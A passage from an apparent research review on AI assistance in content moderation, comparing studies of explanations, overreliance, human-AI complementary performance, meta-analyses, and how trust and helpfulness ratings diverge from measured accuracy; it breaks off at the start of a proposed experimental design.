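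The 20% figure calls for some caution. There were 2,400 participants, eight versions of each tweet and three ratings per version, which works out at one tweet per person. Another three people could easily rate a disputed tweet differently, even if the explanations persuaded no one. Still, the study tested how convincing a wrong argument can be when a model is instructed to make one, and a stronger model than GPT-3 would presumably argue better. Wang, Hee and colleagues found that showing both explanations could reduce the risk of misleading people.

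### Giving people something to check

Participants in the GPT-3 study could compare an explanation only with the tweet and their own knowledge. In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could open the two documents on which an AI system had based its answer. The 208 crowd workers each judged predictions about eight claims. The system labelled every claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. For each claim, participants chose either to use the prediction or to do more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the system's uncertainty.

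| Explanation | Used the prediction when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Overall, participants followed 73.4% of the correct predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they could often tell them apart. The type of explanation had no significant effect. Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That may be true, but the study was too small to establish it. Each group made about 280 decisions on wrong predictions. Participants followed these predictions 4 points more often when given reasons for the verdict, but the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points even if the decisions are independent.

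Without an explanation, participants opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. People apparently treated the explanation as a partial substitute for reading the documents. This did no measurable harm in this study, but the explanations quoted or summarised the documents, and a less faithful summary might have misled the people who skipped the originals.

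The study didn't record participants' first answers, so it can't show how many changed their minds. Choosing "do more research" also isn't quite the same as rejecting the prediction. Someone who chose it when the AI was right may have been sensibly cautious, but the decision looks like underreliance. The researchers adopted this choice after a pilot in which people asked to judge the claims themselves often read the documents and ignored the AI. The change made the experiment more informative about the AI but less like moderation, where the moderator has to decide about the post.

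In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints the study, Sun (2026) warns that a persuasive explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer and so give people unjustified confidence in it. Participants could check an explanation against the documents, but not against the model's workings.

### One suggestion or arguments on both sides

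Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether arguments for and against protect people from a mistaken AI. Their 450 participants in Germany looked through a feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones and had to report the illegal posts under the right legal provision. The illegal posts were variants of the same case, such as two posts describing foreigners or refugees as parasites or an infestation.

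A third of the participants had an assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. Another third had an assistant that listed arguments for and against several provisions without recommending any, a format Tim Miller proposed in 2023 as *evaluative AI*. The rest worked without AI. Both assistants gave correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other, in an order that varied between participants.

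The wrong advice came in three kinds. The examples are for a post that incites hatred.

| Planted error | Example of the wrong provision |
|---|---|
| Near miss: similar, but not the right one | Incitement to crime |
| Overbreadth: related, but too broad | Insult |
| Out of scope: legally irrelevant | Forgery of data |

Both assistants favoured the same wrong provision for a given case. The first highlighted it, while the second gave stronger arguments for it than for the other provisions. The next table shows how often participants chose the right provision.

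| | One justified suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The 28-point difference on wrong advice is large, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The 4.7-point difference on correct advice could be due to chance, although the researchers could not show that the two formats were equally good. If both differences are real, the better format depends on how often the AI is wrong. Showing arguments for and against would give higher accuracy only if the AI erred on more than about one illegal post in seven, and in the experiment it erred on half.

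Near misses did the most harm, and arguments for and against helped most with them. The paper reports that these arguments multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11, but that figure applies only to near misses. The overall percentages give a factor of 3.3. For out-of-scope errors, the paper's estimates imply a factor of about 0.8, which means no advantage, presumably because few people needed help to see that an angry post about refugees was not data forgery. Near misses are the errors one would expect from a capable model, so the average over the three kinds of error may understate how useful the arguments would be with such a model.

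The format may explain only part of the improvement. The second assistant often gave unlikely provisions only minimal or placeholder arguments, so participants could have used the provisions with real arguments as a shortlist. Participants who rejected the first assistant's suggestion, by contrast, had to search the other provisions without help. A study could test this explanation by providing fully written arguments for every provision.

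It is also unclear how either assistant compares with no assistant, because the accuracy tests cover only the two groups with AI. Accuracy with the single suggestion fell from 86.7% when the advice was right to 46.0% when it was wrong, so the advice clearly influenced people. But how much the bad advice hurt depends on how accurate people would have been without any. If they would have been right 80% of the time, good advice raised accuracy by about 7 points and bad advice lowered it by 34. If they would have been right 50% of the time, good advice raised it by about 37 points and bad advice lowered it by 4.

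The appendix compares the quality of the reasons that all three groups wrote for their reports. Unaided participants scored between 0.05 and 0.15 points lower than those with the single suggestion, on scales from 1 to 5, and none of these differences was statistically significant. These figures therefore do not support the abstract's statement that a single suggestion "can degrade" people's reasons. Arguments for and against did not significantly improve the reasons either. The researchers suggest that this format helps people choose a provision but not write a justification, and that the detailed reporting form may already have prompted everyone to give decent reasons.

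Choosing better provisions did not lead participants to choose milder penalties. When the planted error was too broad, 91.7% of participants who saw arguments for and against chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw the single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these posts were illegal, so removing them may have been right, although the paper calls this over-removal.

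The researchers excluded 39 people for technical problems or for reporting a harmless post, which left 450 participants. These exclusions came after people had used the assistants, so if one format made people more likely to report harmless posts, the results would not show it.

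## Whether a person with AI does better than either alone

Some platforms already let software decide many posts without review, so a moderator with AI help has two rivals: the same moderator without help, and the AI by itself. *Complementary performance* means doing better than both. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight earlier comparisons in which people did better with AI than without it. In every one, the AI alone did better still. Three of them show the pattern:

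| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46% | 74% | 75% |

As the hotel reviews suggested earlier, such gains can come from accepting the AI's answers, so they don't show that a person with AI does better than the AI alone. Comparing against the unaided person is still the right test where a platform wants a person to decide anyway, as Meta does for appeals against disabled accounts.

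### When two imperfect judges can beat the better one

Suppose a moderator and a classifier are each right about 80 posts in 100. If they are wrong about the same 20, no way of combining their answers can exceed 80%. If their mistakes never coincide, at least one of them is right about every post, and the moderator would score 100% if she could always tell whose answer was right. If she couldn't tell and settled their 40 disagreements by tossing a coin, she would average 80%.

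Complementary performance therefore needs enough posts on which only one of the two is right, and a person who can tell which one it is. The share corrected and the share kept, the two measures of reliance from Schemmer and colleagues, make this exact. Let A be the number of posts that only the AI would judge correctly, and P the number that only the person would. If she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, she and the AI together beat the AI alone when

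share kept × P > (1 − share corrected) × A

and beat the person alone when

share corrected × A > (1 − share kept) × P

To beat the AI, a moderator must catch its mistakes more times than she rejects its corrections. The moderator in the earlier example of 100 posts didn't do this with either explanation, scoring 78% with one and 79% with the other, while the AI alone scored 80%.

### An experiment that gave people a fair chance

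Bansal and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had given people little chance to improve on the AI, because it was much better than they were. They therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

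On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation scored 88%. On all three tasks, people with any form of AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved on showing just the recommendation and its confidence. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer also made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

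The experiment shows that a person with AI can do better than either alone, but under conditions moderators rarely have. Bansal and colleagues used only unambiguous reviews, told participants after each answer whether they were right, and paid those judging reviews a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer version that covers only generative AI and is kept up to date by AI agents. Its October 2026 run drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives average differences, measured in standard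 deviations (Hedges' *g*), with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Person with AI, compared with | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People usually do better with AI help than without it, but the combination usually does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The 2026 figure for the second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself.

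In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, like most moderation experiments, the combination showed a loss of 0.27. On tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, it showed a gain of 0.19 that could be due to chance.

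Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. In an experiment of the same design with fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Giving too much weight to their own opinion lowers people's accuracy much more when the AI is the better judge than when they are. This can't explain the bird result, though, because to reach 90% people must have recognised many of the cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong.

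Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over the person alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such association with gains over the better of the person and the AI. This would be expected if explanations mainly persuade people to accept advice from an AI that performs better than they do. But the evidence is weak because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

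People assisted by AI have outperformed the AI alone in some moderation experiments but not in others. In Carvallo and colleagues' study, participants who saw intent tags scored 79%, above both the classifier and unaided people. Guo's participants reached 61% with complementary signals, far below the 88% the model could have scored alone. In BiasX, people who saw GPT-3.5's explanations correctly classified about 77% of posts as toxic or non-toxic, but they would have done better to accept every explanation, since 83% were correct.

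### What could verify that a post is hateful

*In Search of Verifiability* offers a reason why explanations so rarely produce complementary performance. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can follow it to see whether it reaches the exit.

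A person who can easily check an AI's answers benefits even from an AI that is usually wrong. Suppose someone sorts pictures into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, and an AI is right only 10% of the time. If she can always recognise the AI's right answers, she will reach 82%, because she accepts those answers and gets 80% of the other 90% right herself.

Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published experiments. In the five where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people with AI did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's prediction and confidence were enough without an explanation. This fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable, which may have influenced their decisions. A stricter test would have people classify the tasks without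 knowing the results.

They rightly list the toxicity highlighting in the Wikipedia study by Carton and colleagues as unverifiable. Other explanations of moderation decisions are easier to check. A moderator can look up a claim that "88" is a neo-Nazi code. She can check a claim that a comment mocks the victim of an attack by reading the thread to see who the victim was, and a claim that a post targets a protected group by comparing the group with the list in the policy.

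These checks settle questions of fact, but a moderation decision usually also requires judgment. Looking up the code doesn't prove that the author meant it, since 88 could also be a darts score. No source can settle whether "too lazy to sort their own recycling" is an insult or a neighbourly tease. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychology between *intellective* tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and *judgmental* tasks, which call for an evaluation. Moderation involves both. An explanation can help a moderator verify what a post means and which rule applies, but it can only offer arguments about whether the post is bad enough to break the rule.

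Explanations are also less useful for checking a verdict of "no violation", because no highlighted phrase can prove that a post is harmless. The moderator still has to read the whole post and consider every rule. Explanations should therefore be more helpful for catching wrongful flags than missed violations. But the AI may give a bad reason for a correct flag, and a moderator who rejects the reason may then let the post through.

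### Deciding where to trust a classifier

A person can also check a classifier's record on a whole class of posts and decide once whether to trust it on that class. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to do this with keyword rules. The system reported only the comments that contained a keyword the participant had chosen and that the classifier labeled toxic.

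The classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments, and the other half wrote rules for Reddit comments. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) with the share of toxic comments it finds, fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to about 0.6 on Reddit. Even when it reported only the Reddit comments that it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, only 58% of its reports were correct.

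Participants searched for a word, read the comments that contained it and decided whether to turn the word into a rule. They had to write at least ten rules, and they earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones. One group saw the classifier's predictions, a second also saw highlighted words, and a third saw all of this plus a list of the 15 words the classifier relied on most often. A fourth group worked without the classifier, and its rules reported every comment containing a chosen word, much as Reddit's AutoModerator does.

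| Rules combined with the classifier | Wikipedia (familiar) | Reddit (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, compared with the classifier alone | Higher | Higher |
| Precision of the full set of rules, compared with keywords alone | Higher | No better, and lower with the word list |
| Toxic minus harmless comments reported, compared with keywords alone | Higher | No better, and lower with the word list |

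On Wikipedia, the rules and the classifier together performed better than either the classifier or the keywords alone, which Lai and colleagues call complementary performance. One successful rule was the word "you", which would be a poor keyword by itself, but the classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. On Reddit, the rules improved a weak classifier, but the combination was no more useful than a plain list of words.

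On Wikipedia, the rules improved precision. The study measures coverage, meaning how many toxic comments the system catches, only in the last row of the table, where it is combined with precision. A rule can only remove comments from the classifier's list of suspects, so the combination can never catch more toxic comments than the classifier alone. A stricter threshold would also shorten the list and usually raise precision. To show that people added something a stricter threshold could not, the rules would have to outperform a classifier that flagged equally few comments.

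Neither kind of explanation improved precision. The list of 15 words helped people write rules faster, apparently because they copied from it, but many of those words made poor rules on Reddit. The classifier's predictions could also mislead people. "Fuck" was a good rule on Wikipedia but a worse one on Reddit, where people often swear harmlessly. Between 55% and 59% of the Reddit participants with the classifier chose "fuck" as a rule, while it was not among the ten most popular choices of participants without the classifier.

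Dividing the work in this way deserves more study. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show a clear effect. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results relative to both the unaided person and whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

### How well current models do alone and with review

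A current model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the posts it is tested on. GPT-6 Sol, as mentioned earlier, does far better on test cases for known weaknesses than on ordinary posts. A whole platform is harder still because hate speech is rare there. For example, a model might detect 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 2% of the others. If half the posts are hateful, 98% of its flags are correct, but only about 12% are correct at the 0.29% rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter.

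Their tests on a representative day of tweets show the same problem. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a classifier ranks every hateful tweet above all the others. The best specialised classifiers scored from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French, with 0.11 in English. GPT-5.1, a general model since overtaken by newer ones, found most of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged a great many others. The prompt may partly explain these errors, because it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or incitement to violence.

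These scores are too poor for automatic removal but good enough for triage, since on average half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Tonneau and colleagues simulated triage that also took account of the attention each tweet was getting. With the staffing that X reported in 2023, moderators would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

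The simulated moderators recognised every hateful tweet they reviewed. Real moderators would miss some, since even the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.50). The simulation therefore shows how well AI can find posts for people to review, but does not test whether people then decide better than the AI would.

One might expect people to help AI most on subtle posts. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 4,745 hateful posts as a reasonable-sounding argument for the same hostile conclusion. Two further versions made the argument subtler, first by replacing the group's name with a coded reference and then by hiding the hostility behind disclaimers and hints. The table shows how often models recognised the posts as hateful.

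| Version | Average of 12 models | GPT-5-mini | People who found the hostility inferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | 91.6% | – |
| Reasonable-sounding argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 85% |
| Coded group | 32.9% | 49.4% | 76% |
| Disclaimers and hints | 21.2% | 49.8% | 64% |

The last column shows the majority votes of three annotators who checked 500 cases. They could infer a hostile message in only 64% of the subtlest posts, so some of the models' apparent misses may be rewrites that failed to convey one. The annotators also had an easier task than the models, because they were checking for a message they knew might be there. Most of the models were small, and GPT-5-mini is neither large nor recent, so today's best models may well do better.

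A larger difficulty in applying these figures to moderation is that Su and colleagues designed the rewritten posts to comply with platform policies. A moderator who recognised the hostility might still be right to leave such a post up, and a model's "not hateful" label may match the decision the policy requires.

The researchers also gave three models the unstated step in each argument, for example that the group harms the community. On the subtlest posts, one model's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. This may not show that explanations help by spelling out what a post implies, because the added sentence is itself hostile and may only have lowered the model's threshold for answering "hateful". The test contained no harmless posts that could rule this out. A moderator would also have to check whether the post really implies the added sentence, which is often the point in dispute.

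### What a study of an older classifier still shows

The effect of AI help on accuracy measured with an old classifier does not carry over to a new one. If participants in the Wikipedia study had been equally willing to follow a model that was usually right, they would have been more accurate, even if the explanations were no better. For the same reason, complementary performance, in which a person with AI does better than either alone, becomes harder to reach as models improve. Combinations fall furthest short of it when the AI is more accurate than the person, and Meta says its systems already make fewer mistakes than its reviewers.

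Findings about how people respond to what they read should stay valid longer. GPT-3.5's mistaken explanation of the Alabama joke led participants to let the joke through, and the same explanation from a newer model would presumably have the same effect. Comparisons between ways of presenting the same advice are also fairly likely to hold. But a newer model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, so older experiments may overstate how many AI errors a moderator would catch today.

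Researchers can update part of an old study without recruiting new participants. If they have the posts and each participant's unaided decisions, they can run a current model on the same posts and count how often only the model is right and how often only the person is right. The second count limits how much a person could improve on the model. If it is close to zero, no explanation can produce complementary performance on those posts, and a new experiment needs different posts.

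## Trust and helpfulness ratings compared with measured accuracy

Experiments that measured both accuracy and perceived usefulness give reasons to doubt that people's ratings of AI help show whether it improved their decisions. Many researchers ask people whether the help was useful, and some treat a favourable answer as evidence that decisions improved. Asking takes one question, while measuring accuracy requires reference labels, many judgments and a comparison group that works without the help.

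### What the questions ask

Trust is the belief that one can depend on the AI, while perceived helpfulness is a judgment about the explanation. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019) further distinguishes trust in a whole model from trust in one of its decisions. Trust and perceived helpfulness can move in opposite directions. For example, a moderator may find highlighted words very helpful because they show her that the classifier has misread the post, and therefore trust the classifier less.

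Trust and helpfulness ratings are different from reliance, which researchers observe in people's decisions, but the terms "trust" and "reliance" are often confused. Papenmeier measures reliance by counting how often people change an answer to match the classifier's, but calls it "observed trust". Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, also measure reliance when they treat a preference for the AI's answer over one's own as an objective measure of trust.

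| Instrument | Sample statement or question | When participants answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | "Automated systems generally work well." | Usually before the task |
| Trust in a particular system | "I can rely on the system." | After the task |
| Perceived usefulness | "Using the AI assistance improved the quality of my reporting decisions." | After the task |
| Single rating | One to five stars for how helpful the highlighting was | With each post |

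Propensity to trust is a trait people bring to the experiment. Measuring it can show whether one group happened to contain more trusting people, but not whether an AI earned participants' trust. Sekwenz and colleagues measured it with three statements before participants reported illegal posts. Adjusting for the answers, legal knowledge and familiarity with AI hardly changed the estimated advantage of arguments for and against.

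The second instrument in the table usually has many statements. Papenmeier used a published questionnaire with 19, which participants answered on a five-point scale. Some are about the system itself, but others are about its developers, automation in general, or the participant's past use of similar systems. A better classifier would not change the answers to these other statements, so averaging all 19 makes the differences in trust between classifiers look smaller.

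Researchers often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether answers to related statements rise and fall together. Schmitt and colleagues report values above 0.7 for all their scales, which is usually considered acceptable. This shows that people answered consistently, but they may still have misjudged how much the AI helped them.

The usefulness statements come from research on why people adopt new software. To respond to the one in the table, participants have to estimate the effect that the experiment is supposed to measure. Sekwenz and colleagues used it along with statements about control, such as "I could easily override or ignore the AI's suggestions when I wanted to." They report no results for either set, so readers can't tell whether participants preferred the single suggestion, which misled them more often, to the arguments for and against.

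A single rating is noisier than a long questionnaire, but a researcher can compare it with the participant's decision on the same post.

### Three classifiers and three kinds of highlighting

Papenmeier's experiment is unusual because it varied both how accurate the AI was and whether its explanations were truthful. She asked 327 people to imagine that they ran the social media accounts of a television channel for 15- to 20-year-olds and had to find offensive tweets. After she excluded those who failed an attention check or didn't finish, nine groups of 30 to 38 people remained.

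Each group worked with one of three classifiers, which were right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. The last was a copy of the first that Papenmeier had trained on reversed labels. All groups saw the classifier's verdict. Some also saw four highlighted words that had influenced the verdict, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. The first kind of highlighting is called "truthful" because it shows what influenced the classifier, even when the verdict is wrong. Papenmeier checked the highlighting by giving the classifiers only the highlighted words. They repeated at least 97% of their verdicts from the truthful words, but only 72% to 77% from the random ones.

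Participants judged 15 tweets alone. With the classifier's help, they then judged the same tweets in a new order, described as "very similar" tweets, and filled in the trust questionnaire. The last two columns of the table use the measures of reliance from Schemmer and colleagues. The totals are calculated from the numbers and rates of switches in the thesis.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighting | Trust score | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
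|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Truthful | 2.68 | 32 of 105 (30%) | 4 of 11 |
| 97% | Random | 2.68 | 22 of 104 (21%) | 2 of 12 |
| 97% | None | 3.00 | 31 of 98 (32%) | 1 of 17 |
| 76% | Truthful | 2.63 | 22 of 70 (31%) | 10 of 86 (12%) |
| 76% | Random | 2.21 | 17 of 80 (21%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| 76% | None | 2.63 | 20 of 67 (30%) | 7 of 76 (9%) |
| 3% | Truthful | 1.92 | 1 of 6 | 27 of 445 (6%) |
| 3% | Random | 1.95 | 1 of 4 | 23 of 334 (7%) |
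| 3% | None | 2.02 | 2 of 6 | 31 of 337 (9%) |

The trust scores look low for a 1-to-5 scale partly because the thesis reverses the negative statements by subtracting the answers from 5 instead of 6. Someone who chose the middle answer throughout would score about 2.5 or 2.7 instead of 3, depending on how the positive and negative statements were combined.

The classifier's accuracy affected trust most. Among people who saw no highlighting, the average trust score fell from 3.00 to 2.63 to 2.02 as the classifier became less accurate. Explanations never raised trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a paper on the same experiment, concludes that both kinds of highlighting reduced trust in the most accurate classifier, but only random highlighting reduced trust in the middle one.

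Papenmeier suggests that people assume a classifier reasons as they do until the highlighted words show them otherwise. The ratings of understanding fit this idea. Participants rated how confident they were that they understood the system, including the reasons for its decisions. With the best classifier, those who saw no highlighting were, if anything, more confident than those who saw truthful highlighting, with an average of 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.94.

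The thesis reports a conflict between trust and behaviour. People trusted the best classifier most when it had no highlighting, but they were more likely to give up a right answer for its wrong one when they saw truthful highlighting. The second finding rests on four switches out of 11 with truthful highlighting, compared with one out of 17 without it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

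The corrected answers are better evidence because there are many more of them. With the best classifier, people accepted good advice about equally often with truthful highlighting (30%) and without any (32%), although their trust scores differed clearly. Random highlighting seems to have made people less willing to accept good advice from the two better classifiers. Acceptance fell by about 10 percentage points across the two, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the decisions are independent. Trust in the middle classifier also fell with random highlighting. Trust and reliance therefore partly agreed, but a researcher with only the questionnaire would have wrongly expected truthful highlighting to make people reject more of the best classifier's advice.

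### Ratings as a substitute for performance

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether proxy tasks and subjective ratings can replace measuring performance on real decisions. They ran two online experiments about the nutritional content of meals, and a smaller study in which people thought aloud. In the proxy task, participants used the explanations to predict what the AI would decide. In the real task, they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Performance on the proxy task did not predict performance on the real task, and neither did trust and preference ratings from people doing the real task.

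Ratings may be more informative in moderation, where people judge language they use every day. But given this evidence, researchers who want to use ratings in place of accuracy need to show that the ratings track it.

### Ratings in the moderation experiments

BiasX shows the clearest mismatch between ratings and accuracy in moderation. After participants had judged all 30 posts, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. Of those given model explanations, 77.1% agreed, as did 78.1% of those given expert explanations. Yet on the hard toxic posts, participants with model explanations correctly judged whether a post was toxic only 56.4% of the time, and those with expert explanations 64.1%.

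Five of the 30 model explanations were wrong, four of them on hard toxic posts. A participant who read that the Alabama joke was about two unrelated websites had no reason to think she had missed a stereotype, so she could not rate the explanation lower for that error. She may also have answered the question truthfully, because the model correctly pointed out stereotypes in other posts, and people can become more aware of stereotypes without making better decisions overall.

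The two percentages are nearly equal, but with about 113 people in each group, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 11 points. The survey could easily have missed a real difference in opinion as large as the difference in accuracy.

In the experiment by Carvallo and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to better explanations. They rated the usefulness of the highlighted words from 1 to 5 on the same screen where they classified the post.

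| Highlighting | Usefulness rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real intent tags | 3.81 | 79% |
| Random intent tags | 2.69 | 66% |
| Real group tags | 3.46 | 68% |
| Random group tags | 2.54 | 64% |

Accuracy was 67% on posts without highlighting, 1 point higher with group tags and 12 points higher with intent tags. Participants also rated intent tags above group tags, and they rated both well above random tags, probably because anyone can see that a tag is on the wrong word. The ratings were a much poorer guide to the size of the benefit, since group tags were rated only 0.35 below intent tags. The posts shown with group tags may have been harder, which could account for part of the difference in accuracy.

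According to the abstract, intent tags raised perceived helpfulness by 41% over "the control group". That figure matches the comparison with random tags, since people who saw plain posts had no highlighting to rate. Percentages are a poor way to compare ratings because they depend on where the scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the increase would have been 66%.

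Participants who saw the classifier's probability instead rated how certain the model seemed. The average was 3.08 for real probabilities and 3.12 for random ones. Carvallo and colleagues take this to mean that people could not reliably recognise a meaningful probability, but this doesn't follow from the averages alone. If the random numbers were about as high as the real ones overall, a participant who read every number correctly would give both the same average rating. These averages also can't be compared with the 3.81 for intent tags, because they are not usefulness ratings.

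Users' ratings also diverged from measured accuracy in a study of false news that included professionals. Schmitt and colleagues had 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists judge eight news items, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right about six of them. One version showed only the AI's rating of how truthful the item was. Another added highlighting and a readability score, and a third added a written explanation.

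Crowd workers and journalists both rated the explanations significantly more useful in the two versions that included them. Crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% alone to 82% with the AI, while journalists' accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Journalists who already outperform the AI have little to gain from it, and they may have valued the explanations for other reasons, such as seeing which claims to check. But only eight to ten journalists used each version, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Part of the rise in ratings was also almost guaranteed, because people using the first version, which had no explanations, still had to rate their usefulness.

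### Studies without a measure of correct decisions

Some studies collect only ratings. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy a system that explains its classifications of abusive language is, compared with one that only classifies. The participants then read model-written explanations for a sample of 70 texts and answered again. Their usefulness ratings fell by 48% and their trustworthiness ratings by 64%.

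The experts were evidently disappointed with the explanations. They complained of contradictions, vagueness and cultural stereotypes, especially where a text was sarcastic or self-deprecating. However, the explanations came from models such as FLAN-T5 and a small version of Llama 2, which are far behind current ones. Nobody in the study had to moderate a post, so the results can't show whether the explanations would have helped or misled a moderator.

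*Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, by Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues, substitutes agreement for accuracy. The study gave 40 volunteers posts with a suggested label from a person, an AI, a person who had revised the AI's label, or an AI with a dashboard of explanations. For German posts, volunteers agreed with the suggestion most often (76%) when they saw the dashboard. The paper concludes that explanations improve moderators' decision-making.

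Agreement with a model's suggestions indicates better decisions only if the suggestions are right. The German model was right 68% of the time about whether a post was hateful, and 48% about which of three kinds of hate it expressed. Greater agreement with such a model could easily mean worse decisions. For English posts, volunteers agreed most with the labels that a person had revised. The 40 volunteers were split across two languages and four kinds of suggestion, leaving about five people in each group, so differences in agreement between groups could be due to chance.

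### Why people misjudge the help they receive

Participants who see an explanation with a post don't learn what they would have decided without it. They may credit the explanation for a judgment they would have made anyway, or believe they decided on their own when the explanation persuaded them. If they record an answer before seeing the explanation, they can tell whether they changed it, but not whether the change was an improvement, unless the researchers tell them the correct answer.

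Without correct answers, one thing she can go by is how often the AI agrees with her. Suppose she is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a yes-or-no task, they agree with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a*

The moderator in the earlier example, who was right about 70 posts in 100, agreed with an 80% accurate AI on 62. She would agree with a 90% accurate AI on 66, so a 10-point improvement in accuracy would look to her like a 4-point one. On posts where she is right only half the time, she agrees equally often with any AI, regardless of its accuracy. On posts where she is usually wrong, she agrees less often with a more accurate AI, so it looks worse to her.

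The difficulty of the posts could explain why Papenmeier's participants recognised a bad classifier while those in BiasX could not tell good explanations from bad. Papenmeier chose tweets on which the original annotators had agreed as fully as possible, so most people could see when the classifier was wrong. In BiasX, people often misjudged the hard posts. If so, ratings are least informative on the posts where moderators most need help.

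Fluent writing makes the problem worse because a well-written mistake may be harder to spot than a random highlight. In the GPT-3 experiment described earlier, people found some of the model's wrong arguments more persuasive than its correct ones.

Participants may also give high ratings out of politeness. They can usually guess that the researchers hope the new tool works, and crowd workers may worry that a negative answer will affect their pay. Carvallo's random tags give a rough idea of how favorably people can rate a useless explanation. Participants rated them above 2.5 out of 5, although people who saw them were no more accurate than people who saw plain posts. Some of the random tags will have marked relevant words, however, so politeness doesn't explain the whole rating.

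### Measuring both in one experiment

To find out whether trust and helpfulness ratings reflect better decisions, researchers need to collect ratings and decisions from the same people on the same posts. They also need to include explanations that the researchers know to be useless.

1. Show everyone the same predictions, including some wrong ones. Randomly assign participants to see a real explanation, a sham explanation or none.
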